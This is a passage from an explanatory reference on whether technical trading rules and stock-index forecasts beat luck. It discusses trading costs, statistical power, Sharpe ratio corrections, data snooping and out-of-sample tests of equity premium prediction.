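Most of these tests assume that a trader can calculate a signal from the closing price and then trade at that same price. When Sullivan and colleagues tested the rules with a one-day delay, the best return, 7.8 percent a year, came from a different rule, which compares a two-day average with a 75-day one. The five-day rule was also among the 7,846 candidates, so it returned at most 7.8 percent a year, at least 9.4 points less than without the delay. An additional one-way trading cost of 0.07 percent would have reduced its return by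 9.4 points.

The delay also hurt the more realistic trader, who followed whichever rule had made the most money so far. The return fell from 14.9 percent a year to 4.6 percent, barely more than the 4.3 percent from buy-and-hold. The best Sharpe ratio was no longer significant (p = 0.26). But a full day's delay is a harsh assumption for a modern trader, who can calculate the signal a few minutes before the close.

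In an early study of filter rules, Sidney Alexander reported in 1961 that small filters beat buy-and-hold on stock indexes, but he assumed that a trader could buy at exactly the price that triggered the signal. According to *The Profitability of Technical Analysis* (Park and Irwin, 2004), Mandelbrot pointed out that prices often jump past the trigger, so the trader buys higher and sells lower than planned. When Alexander repeated the test with closing prices, only the largest filter, 45.6 percent, still beat buy-and-hold by a substantial margin after commissions.

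### What a coin toss costs

A trader who tosses a coin every day to decide between long and short changes position on half of all days, or 126 times a year. Each change involves twice the capital, so the trader buys or sells 252 times the capital in a year. At a one-way cost of 0.05 percent, that takes

252 × 0.05 = 12.6 percent a year.

Over ten years, the trader would lose 72 percent of their money to these costs. A trader who tosses the coin to choose between long and cash trades half as much and pays 6.3 percent a year. If the index premium is 6 percent, this trader earns half of it on average, or 3 percent, and ends up about 3 percent a year behind someone who stayed in cash.

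| Strategy | Times capital traded per year | Annual cost at 0.013% | At 0.05% | At 0.49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily coin toss, long or short | 252 | 3.3% | 12.6% | 123% |
| Daily coin toss, long or cash | 126 | 1.6% | 6.3% | 62% |
| Five-day rule | 126 | 1.6% | 6.3% | 62% |
| Ten switches a year, long or cash | 10 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

(An annual cost can exceed 100 percent because the trader pays a share of whatever capital remains at each trade.)

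A random benchmark that trades too often makes an unskilled rule look skilled. Suppose an unskilled rule is in the market half the time and switches ten times a year. If each switch costs 0.05 percent, the rule pays 0.5 percent a year. A daily coin toss with the same exposure switches about 126 times and pays 6.3 percent, so the rule leads by 5.8 points a year on average because it trades less. With index volatility of 17 percent a year, the average annual returns of many such coin-toss strategies over ten years would have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points (0.5 × 17/√10). An unskilled rule with average luck would beat about 98 percent of them.

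The comparison can also hide real skill. A rule with some timing skill that trades often may do worse than a random strategy that rarely trades, because its trading costs are higher.

Matching the number of trades, as lottery trading does, solves both problems. If the rule and the random strategy trade the same amount K at the same one-way cost c, both have trading costs of cK, which cancel out of the difference between them. For the same reason, a rule can beat a matched random strategy and still lose money. At a one-way cost of 0.2 percent, the five-day rule's trading costs would have been 25 percent a year, and it would have lost about 8 percent despite excellent timing. A matched random strategy would have lost about 25 percent. To judge whether a rule is worth following, a trader also has to compare it with buy-and-hold, which has almost no trading costs.

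### Rules that lost to their costs

Eugene Fama and Marshall Blume published the best-known early test in 1966. They applied 24 filters, ranging from 0.5 to 50 percent, to the 30 shares in the Dow from 1956 to 1962, not to the index. According to Park and Irwin, the average return across the filters was positive after commissions for only four of the 30 shares. Even without commissions, the filters beat buy-and-hold on only two.

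The smallest filter came closest to success. Its long trades returned 20.9 percent a year before costs, compared with 9.86 percent for buy-and-hold. After a clearinghouse fee of 0.1 percent per round trip, the return was 12.5 percent. That 8.4-point drop implies about 84 round trips a year, so a round-trip cost of 0.13 percent would have eliminated the lead over buy-and-hold. Only exchange members who traded on their own account, and so paid no commission, could trade that cheaply.

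Fama and Blume did not think even these traders would have profited in practice, because the calculation left out operating expenses and the time when money sat idle. If the filter was long half the time and idle money earned nothing, a return of 12.5 percent while invested comes to only about 6 percent a year on the whole capital. Myles Dryden argued in 1969 that Fama and Blume had overstated the buy-and-hold return by about a fifth. With that correction, the long trades of nine filters, rather than three, would have beaten buy-and-hold.

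The rules that Brock and colleagues tested trade less often, so they can bear higher costs. In *Market efficiency and the returns to technical analysis*, Bessembinder and Chan (1998) calculated one-way break-even costs of 0.39 percent over the full record and 0.22 percent since 1975. They considered both small next to recent estimates of actual costs, and concluded that the rules' forecasting power need not contradict market efficiency. The table above supports them for shares, which cost 0.49 percent to buy in the early 1990s. But index futures were already available by then, and Sullivan and colleagues describe the costs of trading them as "quite modest." Costs alone are therefore a less convincing reason for the rules to fail for a futures trader after 1982.

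A break-even cost can also mislead if the researcher picks the rule first and subtracts costs afterward. Bajgrowicz and Scaillet show that costs change which rule wins. From 1939 to 1962, the best rule by Sharpe ratio used a two-day average if trading was free. At a one-way cost of 0.125 percent, the best rule compared 75-day and 250-day averages of on-balance volume. They therefore subtracted costs from every rule before selecting any, and raised the costs until their estimate of the share of truly profitable rules, which allows for lucky ones, fell to zero. They did the same for the portfolios they updated every month:

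| Period | One-way cost that leaves no profitable rules in hindsight | One-way cost that erases the monthly portfolio's later profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1897–1914 | 0.16% | 0.30–0.35% |
| 1915–1938 | 0.35% | 0–0.05% |
| 1939–1962 | 0.70% | 0–0.05% |
| 1962–2011 | None left even at zero cost | No profit even at zero cost |

Bajgrowicz and Scaillet's conclusion that low costs were enough to eliminate the rules' performance is fair for the monthly portfolios after 1914. But 0.70 percent is low only by the standards of the time. It is about half the cost of trading large New York shares in the 1960s and more than fifty times the cost of trading futures around 2011. In the middle of the century, some rules evidently had substantial predictive power that traders could not use because trading was so expensive.

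Their results for short-selling fees are harder to believe. They report that a fee of 0.10 to 0.15 percent a year for borrowing shares would have erased the monthly portfolio's profit from 1897 to 1914, even if trading were otherwise free. Such a fee can lower the annual return by at most 0.15 percentage points. Since the portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 0.47, the fee could erase the profit only if volatility were about 0.3 percent a year or less, which is implausible for a portfolio that bets on the Dow. Perhaps the calculation charged the fee much more often than once a year.

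In recent data, the rules fail even before trading costs. Hambuckers and Heuchenne, in *Estimating the out-of-sample predictive ability of trading rules*, tested 11 types of rule, with 11,668 settings in total, on the Dow from September 2002 to May 2014. Like Brock and colleagues, they built an artificial history by drawing from the residuals of a fitted model. They then built a second history from the residuals that the draws had missed by chance, about 37 percent each time. They chose each rule's best settings on the first history, tested them on the second, and repeated the procedure 500 times.

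Hambuckers and Heuchenne charged no trading costs, yet nine of the 11 types of rule lost money relative to cash on the second histories. The type that had done best on the real prices lost 0.27 percent a year relative to cash, while buy-and-hold gained at least 2.55 percent.

The test puts slow rules at a disadvantage relative to fast ones because the fitted model reproduces mainly short-term patterns in returns. A real trend lasting several months would be largely missing from the artificial histories. Hambuckers and Heuchenne got the same overall result when they resampled blocks of real days, but those blocks averaged only ten days, so this method also breaks up long trends. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against rules that trade on a few days of prices than against a 150-day average.

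### Old prices at new costs

Lower trading costs would greatly improve the early results on paper. At the cost of trading futures in about 2011, the five-day rule would have cost only 1.6 percent a year to trade, which would have reduced its 1897 to 1986 return from 18.7 percent a year to about 17 percent. The slower rules that Brock and colleagues tested would also have stayed well above break-even.

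Trading costs would hardly change the later results. The five-day rule's return from 1987 to 1996 would drop from 2.8 percent a year to about 1.2 percent, well below the Dow's rise of about 12 percent a year. Following the leading rule in S&P 500 futures lost 5.5 percent a year before costs, so lower costs could not have made it profitable. The monthly portfolios have made nothing since 1962.

No one could have traded at the old prices while paying the new costs. A trader in 1925 had to trade each stock in the Dow separately because no single contract covered the index. If trading had been cheap, people would have bought after a rise and sold after a fall until the pattern was too small to trade at a profit. The early profits may have lasted for decades because they were smaller than the cost of the trades needed to earn them.

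Fama and Blume's smallest filter fits this explanation. It beat buy-and-hold by 0.13 percent per round trip, and exchange members paid 0.1 percent in trading costs. If members had competed for the profit, we would expect the remaining advantage to be about as large as their costs. One filter on 30 shares over a few years is weak evidence, but it suggests that the traders with the lowest costs determine how large a pattern can remain in prices, even when everyone else pays far more.

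If an investor pays a manager to follow a trading rule, the rule has to earn much more than its trading costs for the investor to profit. According to Bajgrowicz and Scaillet, a fund trading index futures around 2011 typically charged a management fee of 2 percent a year. Administration and 20 trades a year brought the total to between 2.3 and 3.3 percent, of which trading made up only 0.26 percentage points.

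## How long a record does it take to tell skill from luck?

A trader can estimate trading costs in advance but needs years of results to measure the advantage that has to cover them. The smaller the advantage, the longer this takes, and on a stock index it can take longer than a career.

### Fifteen years for a 52 percent hit rate

Suppose a rule truly predicts the index's direction on 52 percent of days, and a researcher wants to distinguish it from a fair coin. The researcher first has to choose the test's significance level and power. The significance level is the risk of mistaking a coin for a skilled rule, usually set at 5 percent. Power is the chance of recognizing the 52 percent rule as skilled, commonly set at 80 percent.

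To pass at the 5 percent level, the rule must score at least 1.645 standard errors above 50 percent. To pass 80 percent of the time, its true hit rate must be another 0.842 standard errors above that threshold, which leaves room for bad luck. The 2-point gap must therefore equal about 2.49 standard errors. Since one standard error is √(0.25/n), the required number of days is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 3,860,

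or about 15 years. Halving the edge quadruples the number:

| True hit rate | Trading days for 80% power | Years | Gain per year before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 15,460 | 61 | 3.5% |
| 51.5% | 6,870 | 27 | 5.3% |
| 52% | 3,860 | 15 | 7.1% |
| 53% | 1,720 | 7 | 10.6% |
| 55% | 620 | 2.4 | 17.6% |

The last column assumes that the rule is always long or short, that the index moves 0.7 percent up or down on an average day, and that the rule is equally accurate on large and small moves. A 52 percent rule then earns (0.52 − 0.48) × 0.7, or 0.028 percent a day. That adds up to an extra 7 percent a year, a large gain for most investors, but they would have to trade for 15 years to have a good chance of proving that it wasn't luck. If the rule changed direction on half of all days, it would break even at a one-way trading cost of 0.028 percent, so someone trading index futures at 0.013 percent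 could keep about half the gain.

These figures compare the rule with the coin's expected score of 50 percent. Comparing it with a single sequence of coin tosses takes twice as many days, because the coin's score then varies by chance as much as the rule's does.

Six months of trading, roughly the shortest window in the coin-toss study, is 126 days, which gives a standard error of 4.5 points. A rule must be right about 57.3 percent of the time to pass. A rule with a true accuracy of 52 percent passes only 12 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a coin, so failing the test is almost no evidence that a rule lacks skill. Over 15 years, about the length of that study's British and Italian records, the 52 percent rule passes 79 percent of the time, but a 51 percent rule passes only about a third of the time.

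O'Connor (2024) points out in *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio* that low power also makes successes less trustworthy. Suppose one rule in ten is right 52 percent of the time and the rest do no better than a coin flip. About 20 percent of the rules that pass after six months are skilled, compared with about 64 percent after 15 years. The few skilled rules that pass after six months also look far better than they are, since they had to be right at least 57 percent of the time to pass. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) list ignoring power among five recurring errors in the use of the Sharpe ratio.

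### Years needed to judge returns

If a strategy's annual return above cash averages μ with a standard deviation σ, its average over y years has a standard error of σ/√y. Dividing the average by this standard error gives the t-statistic, the number of standard errors by which the strategy beat cash:

t = (μ/σ) × √y = annual Sharpe ratio × √years.

*Notes on the Sharpe ratio* (Pav, 2021) gives a rule of thumb in which the required number of years is c divided by the square of the true annual Sharpe ratio. For a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, c is 2.72 for a power of 50 percent and 6.20 for a power of 80 percent.

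| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years for 50% power | Years for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 25 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Buy-and-hold itself is hard to tell from cash. With a premium of 6 percent a year over cash and volatility of 17 percent, the index has a Sharpe ratio of 0.35, so a researcher would need 50 years of returns to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that premium. *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* reports that American market returns from 2011 to 2020 are consistent with any true ratio between 0.37 and 1.64, at 95 percent confidence.

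The 52 percent rule has a Sharpe ratio of about 0.5 if daily returns follow a bell curve. Testing its returns therefore takes about 24 years, compared with 15 for testing its hit rate. Profits take longer to judge because they depend heavily on a few large moves. They can take less time to judge than the hit rate if a rule is more accurate on days with large moves.

A comparison with a matched random strategy measures only the gain from timing. In the earlier example of a rule that was in the market 60 percent of the time, timing added 0.9 percentage points a year. With index volatility of 17 percent, the noise in that gain is √(0.6 × 0.4) × 17, or 8.3 points a year. The gain is only 0.11 times the noise, so detecting it would take about 530 years of data.

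A comparison with buy-and-hold also depends on ρ, the correlation between the two sets of returns. If both Sharpe ratios are modest, the standard error of their difference is about √(2(1 − ρ)/years). Suppose a strategy's true ratio is 0.25 above that of buy-and-hold. With a correlation of 0.9, detecting the difference takes about 20 years. It takes 45 years for a rule that is fully invested on 60 percent of days, which has a correlation of about 0.77 with the index, and almost 200 years for a rule that is long and short equally often, which has a correlation near zero. O'Connor criticizes the inventors of a widely used test for demonstrating it on two uncorrelated hedge funds with only a decade of data. Over ten years, the funds' true ratios would have to differ by about 1.1 for the test to have 80 percent power.

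### Fat tails and serial dependence

So far the calculations assume independent returns that follow a bell curve. Real returns have fat tails, meaning more extreme days than a bell curve allows. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived the ratio's standard error under several sets of assumptions. A later version, by Mertens, allows for skewed and fat-tailed returns:

standard error = √{[1 − γ₃S + ¼(γ₄ − 1)S²] / n}.

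Here S is the Sharpe ratio per day or month, n is the number of days or months, γ₃ is the skewness (negative if large losses are more common than large gains), and γ₄ is the kurtosis, which measures how fat the tails are. A bell curve has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

The correction is small for most daily strategies because S is small. An annual ratio of 1 is 0.063 a day, so even a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10 lengthen the required record by only about 7 percent. The correction can be large for a fund with high monthly ratios and occasional severe losses. *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) describes a fund with an annual ratio of 1.59 over two years of monthly returns. A test that assumes a bell curve gives a p-value of 0.018. Using the fund's actual skewness of −2.4 and kurtosis of 10.2 raises the p-value to 0.087, and the fund would need a third year at the same ratio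 to pass at the 5 percent level.

Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, used this kind of correction to calculate a minimum track record length, the number of observations after which a measured ratio S is significantly above a benchmark ratio S*:

n = 1 + [1 − γ₃S + ¼(γ₄ − 1)S²] × [1.645 / (S − S*)]².

For a measured annual ratio of 1 in monthly data, López de Prado's tables give a minimum record of 2.9 years against a benchmark of zero if returns follow a bell curve, and 3.6 years if they have moderately fat tails. Raising the benchmark to 0.5 has a much larger effect than fat tails, lengthening these records to 11.4 and 14.2 years. Records of these lengths give only about 50 percent power, because a strategy whose true ratio is 1 will measure below 1 about half the time. For 80 percent power, the record must be more than twice as long.

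If returns are serially dependent, so that good months tend to follow good months, each month adds less new evidence than it would if returns were independent. Pav's correction multiplies the t-statistic by √[(1 − ν)/(1 + ν)], where ν is the correlation between successive returns. A correlation of 0.2 therefore makes the required record 1.2/0.8, or 1.5, times as long.

The same correlation inflates annual ratios calculated from monthly ones. Analysts usually multiply the monthly ratio by √12, or 3.46. *Connecting Sharpe ratio and Student t-statistic, and beyond* (Benhamou, 2018) gives a formula for returns whose correlation fades steadily from month to month. With a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.88, so a monthly ratio of 0.3 becomes 0.86 a year instead of 1.04. Lo found that serial correlation can inflate a hedge fund's annual ratio by as much as 65 percent. The problem should be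 smaller for a strategy that trades index futures, whose daily returns are usually close to uncorrelated. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard error that accounts for a separate form of dependence, the clustering of returns into calm and turbulent spells.

### How searching lengthens the record

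Someone who tries many rules and keeps the best one needs a longer record. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate how long it must be. Over one year, the measured Sharpe ratio of a rule with no skill varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The best of N independent rules without skill then has an expected ratio of about

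M = (1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)),

where γ is 0.577, e is 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard bell-curve variable falls with probability p. Over y years, luck shrinks by a factor of √y. The minimum backtest length is the number of years after which the expected best ratio falls to some level R:

y = (M / R)², which is less than 2 ln(N) / R².

With 45 rules, M is 2.24, so a researcher needs five years of data to bring the expected best ratio down to 1. With two years of data, seven rules are enough to produce a ratio of about 1 by luck.

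The minimum backtest length is a weak requirement, as Bailey and colleagues acknowledge. At that length, we would expect the best of N useless rules to show a ratio of R, so a ratio of R is no evidence of skill. The last column below gives the length of record needed to detect a rule with a true ratio of 1 after correcting for all the rules tried.

| Independent rules tried | Expected best ratio over one year, without skill | Minimum backtest length for a ratio of 1 | Years to detect a true ratio of 1 with 80% power |
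|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 6 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 1.9 years | 11 |
| 45 | 2.2 | 5 years | 15 |
| 7,846 | 3.8 | 14 years | 27 |

A researcher who searches 7,846 independent rules instead of testing one needs a record a little over four times as long to tell skill from luck. For a rule that is right 52 percent of the time, the record would have to cover about 67 years instead of 15.

Bailey and colleagues also searched for a monthly trading pattern in about four years of artificial random-walk prices. They varied the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to exit, and whether to be long or short, testing 8,800 combinations. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 and would have passed an ordinary significance test with a p-value below 0.01. By their formula, the best of 8,800 independent rules would have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 on average. We would expect a best ratio of 1.27 from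 about 100 independent rules, which is plausible because many of the combinations make nearly the same trades.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct a measured Sharpe ratio for the number of trials and the shape of the return distribution. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) applies the correction to the best of 901 ways to trade PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. The deflated ratio was 0.42, far below the 0.95 that a 5 percent test requires. All such corrections require an honest count of the trials, which researchers rarely report.

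A researcher could avoid the count by testing the chosen rule on new data. However, Bailey and colleagues note that holding back part of the old data is unconvincing if the researcher had already seen it. They praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on the next six months of prices. That prevents any search of the test data, but six months is so short that a strategy with a true ratio of 1 would pass a 5 percent test only about 17 percent of the time.

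### Longer records and changing markets

A longer record helps only if the rule keeps working. Suppose a rule has a Sharpe ratio of 1 for ten years and no skill afterward. Its expected t-statistic after y years is then 10/√y, which is 3.2 after ten years, 2.2 after 20 and 1.6 after 40. At the 5 percent level, a researcher with 20 years of data would probably find the rule significant even though it stopped working ten years earlier, while a researcher with 40 years of data would probably miss the ten years of skill.

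To deal with change, researchers repeatedly choose or refit a rule using only earlier data, then record how it does in the following period. A rolling window uses a fixed length of recent data. With a five-year window, prices from 2015 to 2019 determine the rule for 2020, and prices from 2016 to 2020 determine the rule for 2021. An expanding window keeps the same starting date and adds each new year. Sullivan and colleagues' trader, who followed whichever rule had made the most money so far, used an expanding window. Bajgrowicz and Scaillet's monthly portfolios used a rolling window of one month.

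A short window adapts quickly but gives noisy estimates. Suppose a rule with annual volatility of 17 percent had an expected return of 8 percent a year for 20 years and zero for the ten years since. The estimate from an expanding window, which uses all 30 years, now averages 5.3 percent, with a standard error of 3.1 points. The estimate from a five-year window is right on average but has a standard error of 7.6 points. Combining bias and noise, the expanding window has a typical error of 6.2 points, smaller than the five-year window's 7.6, even though two thirds of its data are obsolete. A ten-year window would reduce the typical error to 5.4 points, but only someone who knew when the rule had stopped working could choose it.

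The first window also reduces the data left for testing. With 15 years of prices and a five-year window, only ten years remain, and the chance of detecting a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 falls from 61 to 47 percent. *The bias of IID resampled backtests for rolling-window mean-variance portfolios* (2025) treats the ratio from such a test as an unbiased estimate, but it also assumes that returns are stationary, meaning that their statistical properties stay the same over time. Rolling the window forward does not remove that assumption. If the strategy worked in only half of the test years, its overall ratio would not describe its performance in either half.

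Dividing a record after seeing where the rule seems to start or stop working makes luck easier to mistake for skill, because each possible date is another trial. If a researcher cuts 15 years into five three-year periods and reports only the best, a rule with no skill has a 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent, chance of passing a 5 percent test. Trying every possible starting date raises the chance further, and explaining the chosen date afterward by new technology or new regulation does not lower it. Trying several window lengths and keeping the most profitable also raises the chance.

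An outside event can set the date fairly. Brock and colleagues' data ended in 1986, so later researchers could test the rules on prices from 1987 onward without choosing the date themselves. Without such an event, a researcher can report the results for every date, or treat each combination of rule and date as a separate rule in a test such as the Reality Check.

### What a failure can exclude

*Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026), a study of models that rank shares, accompanies each finding of no difference with the smallest true difference that the test would have detected with 80 percent power. For a single rule that is always long or short, with volatility of 17 percent a year, these are the smallest detectable edges:

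| Length of record | Hit rate against a fair coin | Annual Sharpe ratio | Annual return above cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 61% | 3.5 | 60% |
| One year | 58% | 2.5 | 42% |
| Five years | 53.5% | 1.1 | 19% |
| 15 years | 52% | 0.64 | 11% |
| 100 years | 50.8% | 0.25 | 4% |

If a rule is right on exactly 50 percent of days over 15 years, we can exclude true hit rates above about 51.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. By the earlier calculation, a 51.3 percent hit rate is worth almost 5 percent a year before costs, so the rule could still have an economically useful edge. With the same score over six months, we can exclude only hit rates above 57.3 percent, which would be worth about 26 percent a year.

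A decade of returns can show that a very profitable rule has weakened without showing that it is useless. The five-day rule earned 18.7 percent a year on the Dow up to 1986 and 2.8 percent a year over the next ten years. The standard errors are 1.8 points for the earlier period and 5.4 for the later one, so the drop is about 2.8 times its standard error, which is hard to attribute to luck. But the later returns are still consistent with a true return of almost 12 percent a year before costs.

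## If index returns are not quite random, can they be forecast?

Researchers have rejected the random walk for some stock indexes, but very few forecasts have beaten the historical mean on later data. Tests on returns need less data than tests of trading profits and do not depend on which trading rule is chosen.

### Testing for a random walk

The simplest test uses autocorrelation, the correlation between a return and an earlier one. If the index follows a random walk, the autocorrelation is zero, apart from chance variation. With n returns and constant volatility, its standard error is about 1/√n. Ten years of daily data contain about 2,500 returns, so the standard error is about 0.02, and an autocorrelation of 0.05 is about 2.5 standard errors from zero.

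The way a researcher records prices can create autocorrelation by itself. According to Dimand and Veloce (2010), in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, Alfred Cowles and Herbert Jones reported in 1937 that share price changes had a predictable structure. Later writers, including Malkiel, cited their study as evidence of randomness instead. In 1960 Cowles himself and Holbrook Working traced part of the structure to the use of averaged prices. If the price jumps late in January, the jump raises January's average a little and February's average fully, so it appears in two successive monthly changes. When each monthly average covers many prices, changes in the averages of a pure random walk have an autocorrelation of about 0.25, so a rise is followed by another rise 58 percent of the time.

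Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, tested whether the variance of returns grows in proportion to time. This is the square-root law that also underlies the Hurst exponent, but Lo and MacKinlay worked out how far the result would stray by chance. Their variance ratio is

VR(q) = variance of q-week returns / (q × variance of one-week returns).

On a random walk it equals 1. If ρₖ is the correlation between returns k weeks apart, then approximately

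VR(q) = 1 + 2 × the sum of (1 − k/q)ρₖ for k = 1 to q − 1.

For q = 2, the ratio is 1 + ρ₁. A ratio above 1 means moves tend to continue, and one below 1 means they tend to reverse.

The test remains valid when volatility changes. The variance of a sum of uncorrelated returns is the sum of their variances, even when some weeks are calm and others turbulent, so the ratio still tends toward 1. Changing volatility does affect how widely the ratio varies by chance, and Lo and MacKinlay derived a standard error that allows for this. In a companion paper, *The Size and Power of the Variance Ratio Test in Finite Samples*, they found the test more reliable under changing volatility than two older tests.

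They used 1,216 weekly returns from September 1962 to December 1985, measured from Wednesday to Wednesday to avoid some of the distortions in daily prices. For an index that gives every stock on the New York and American Stock Exchanges the same weight, VR(2) was 1.30, which implies an autocorrelation of about 30 percent. The test rejected the random walk in the full period and in both halves.

The rejection was much weaker for an index that weights shares by company value, as the S&P 500 does, and came mainly from the first half of the period. When Lo and MacKinlay sorted shares into five groups by company size, the weekly autocorrelation was 42 percent for the smallest companies and 14 percent for the largest. With four-week returns, the test generally didn't reject the random walk for either index.

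Individual shares behaved differently, with an average autocorrelation of −3 percent among 625 companies with complete records, which is too small to matter. Lo and MacKinlay suggest that every share's return contains a common part that tends to continue, but that company news hides it. An index averages out the company news and leaves the common part.

Stale prices would also produce positive autocorrelation in an index. Lo and MacKinlay estimated how much by assuming that each share has the same chance of not trading on any day. If 10 percent of shares don't trade, the weekly autocorrelation is only 2.1 percent, and even an unrealistic 50 percent produces only 17 percent. Stale prices therefore can't explain the whole 30 percent, at least if shares go untraded as evenly as the model assumes.

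Later data fit the pattern across company sizes. Yilmaz (2004), in *Market Liquidity, Capitalization and the Random Walk Behavior of Stock Prices*, calculated variance ratios in moving windows up to September 2003. For most of that time, prices came closer to a random walk for larger companies with more easily traded shares.

Eugene Fama and Kenneth French found negative autocorrelation in returns measured over several years, and estimated that past returns predicted 25 to 40 percent of the variation in these long-term returns. That result depends heavily on data from the Depression and the Second World War, and any record contains few independent five-year periods.

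### How much skill is in a small correlation?

A statistically significant autocorrelation may be of little use to a forecaster. A correlation ρ explains a share ρ² of the variance of returns. If returns follow a bell curve and average zero, the chance that two successive returns have the same sign is

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

An autocorrelation of 0.05 therefore explains 0.25 percent of the variance and gives a hit rate of 51.6 percent. The table assumes daily moves of 1 percent and a trader who goes long after a rise and short after a fall.

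| Daily autocorrelation | Variance explained | Hit rate | Years to detect with 80% power | Gain per year before costs | One-way break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04% | 50.6% | 61 | 4% | 0.016% |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 51.6% | 10 | 10% | 0.041% |
| 0.10 | 1% | 53.2% | 2.5 | 20% | 0.085% |

Detecting the 0.05 correlation would take 24 years by counting how often the forecasts get the direction right, but 10 years by measuring the correlation directly, because a hit rate ignores the size of the moves. A futures trader who pays 0.013 percent in trading costs could profit from forecasts with this correlation, but someone who pays 0.05 percent would lose money on them.

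The 30 percent weekly autocorrelation that Lo and MacKinlay found looks far more valuable, because it gives a hit rate of almost 60 percent. If the equally weighted index moves 2 percent in a typical week, the rule gains about 0.48 percent a week before costs and breaks even at a one-way trading cost of 0.6 percent. But trading even the largest New York shares cost about 1.35 percent in the 1960s and early 1970s, and this index consisted mostly of smaller ones. So although the index didn't follow a random walk, most investors couldn't have profited from that.

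### Forecasting the premium

Economists who forecast over months and years usually use more than past prices. They argue, for example, that stocks should return more after prices have fallen low relative to dividends. A typical model is a regression,

next month's premium = a + b × (dividends / price).

Drift matters over these horizons, so the benchmark is the historical mean.

The out-of-sample R² is the forecast skill against that benchmark, measured in squared errors:

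R² = 1 − Σ(xₜ − fₜ)² / Σ(xₜ − x̄ₜ)².

Here xₜ is the premium in month t, fₜ is the model's forecast, and x̄ₜ is the average premium up to the month before. Both forecasts use only information available at the time. A positive value means the model had smaller squared errors than the average did. An in-sample R² is an easier test, because the researcher estimates a and b from the same months the model then forecasts. In such a regression, the in-sample R² can't fall below zero.

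Goyal and Welch, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested the best-known predictors this way. The predictors included ratios of dividends, earnings and book value to price, several interest rates, the amount of new shares companies issued, and a measure based on consumption. Earlier studies had typically reported good in-sample results, but Goyal and Welch found that none of the predictors would have helped an investor beat the historical mean out of sample. In the 2008 published version, they described the models as unstable and noted that much of the earlier support for them came from the oil shock of 1973 to 1975.

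John Campbell and Samuel Thompson replied the same year that many of the regressions do beat the historical mean under two mild restrictions. The coefficient must have the sign theory predicts, and the forecast premium must never be negative. A regression that violates either restriction is probably fitting noise, so imposing them removes some of its worst forecasts.

They also argued that a very small R² can be valuable. Consider an investor who trades off average return against variance, with risk aversion A. If S is the index's monthly Sharpe ratio, the investor earns an average premium of S²/A a month without a predictor and

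(S² + R²) / [A(1 − R²)]

with one. The value of a forecast therefore depends on R² relative to S², which is also small. With the 6 percent premium and 17 percent volatility used earlier, S² is only about 1 percent a month. If R² is 0.5 percent and A is 3, the investor's average premium rises from 4.2 to 6.2 percent a year.

Some of that gain comes from taking more risk. The annual Sharpe ratio rises from 0.35 to about 0.43, so with the same risk the premium would rise to only about 5.1 percent. The calculation also assumes the investor knows the true coefficient. Detecting a true R² of 0.5 percent with 80 percent power takes about 1,240 months, or 103 years, of data.

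Estimating the coefficients of a regression with k predictors from T months of data also adds roughly k/T of the variance of returns to the mean squared forecast error. With one predictor and ten years of data, this is 1/120, or 0.8 percent, which is more than the 0.5 percent that the predictor can explain. The expected out-of-sample R² is then about −0.3 percent. With 50 years of data it would be about +0.3 percent, if the relationship stayed the same.

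Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, retested the 17 original variables and 29 new ones from 26 later papers, using data through the end of 2021. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in sample. Half of the rest performed poorly out of sample. A few still performed reasonably well both in and out of sample.

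Data snooping could explain some of the survivors. In 46 independent tests of useless variables, we would expect two or three to pass at the 5 percent level. An earlier version, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, looked for a similar coefficient in both halves of the record as well as a significant result, which makes a lucky pass less likely. It still called the overall performance disappointing.

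### Is the difference between two forecasts luck?

A positive out-of-sample R² may be luck, just like a hit rate above 50 percent. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a simple test in 1995. For each period, subtract the model's squared error from the benchmark's to get dₜ. Then divide the average difference by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / standard error of d̄.

The 5 percent threshold is again 1.645. The test also works with absolute errors or any other measure of loss. If forecasts cover several months and overlap, one surprise affects several errors in a row, so the standard error must allow for autocorrelation.

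In the invented week at the start of this reference, the historical mean had a skill of 6.5 percent against the no-change forecast, measured by squared errors. The five daily differences in squared error were 19, 19, −31, 39 and 9. Their average is 11 with a standard error of 11.6, so the DM statistic is only 0.95. The lead could plainly be luck, although five days are too few for the bell-curve threshold to be accurate.

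The test is biased against a model that contains the benchmark as a special case. For example, the dividend regression becomes the historical mean if b is zero. Even if b really is zero, the regression estimates a nonzero value from noise, which makes its forecasts worse than the mean's. A useless predictor therefore loses to the benchmark on average, and a useful one has to make up that loss before the test can detect it.

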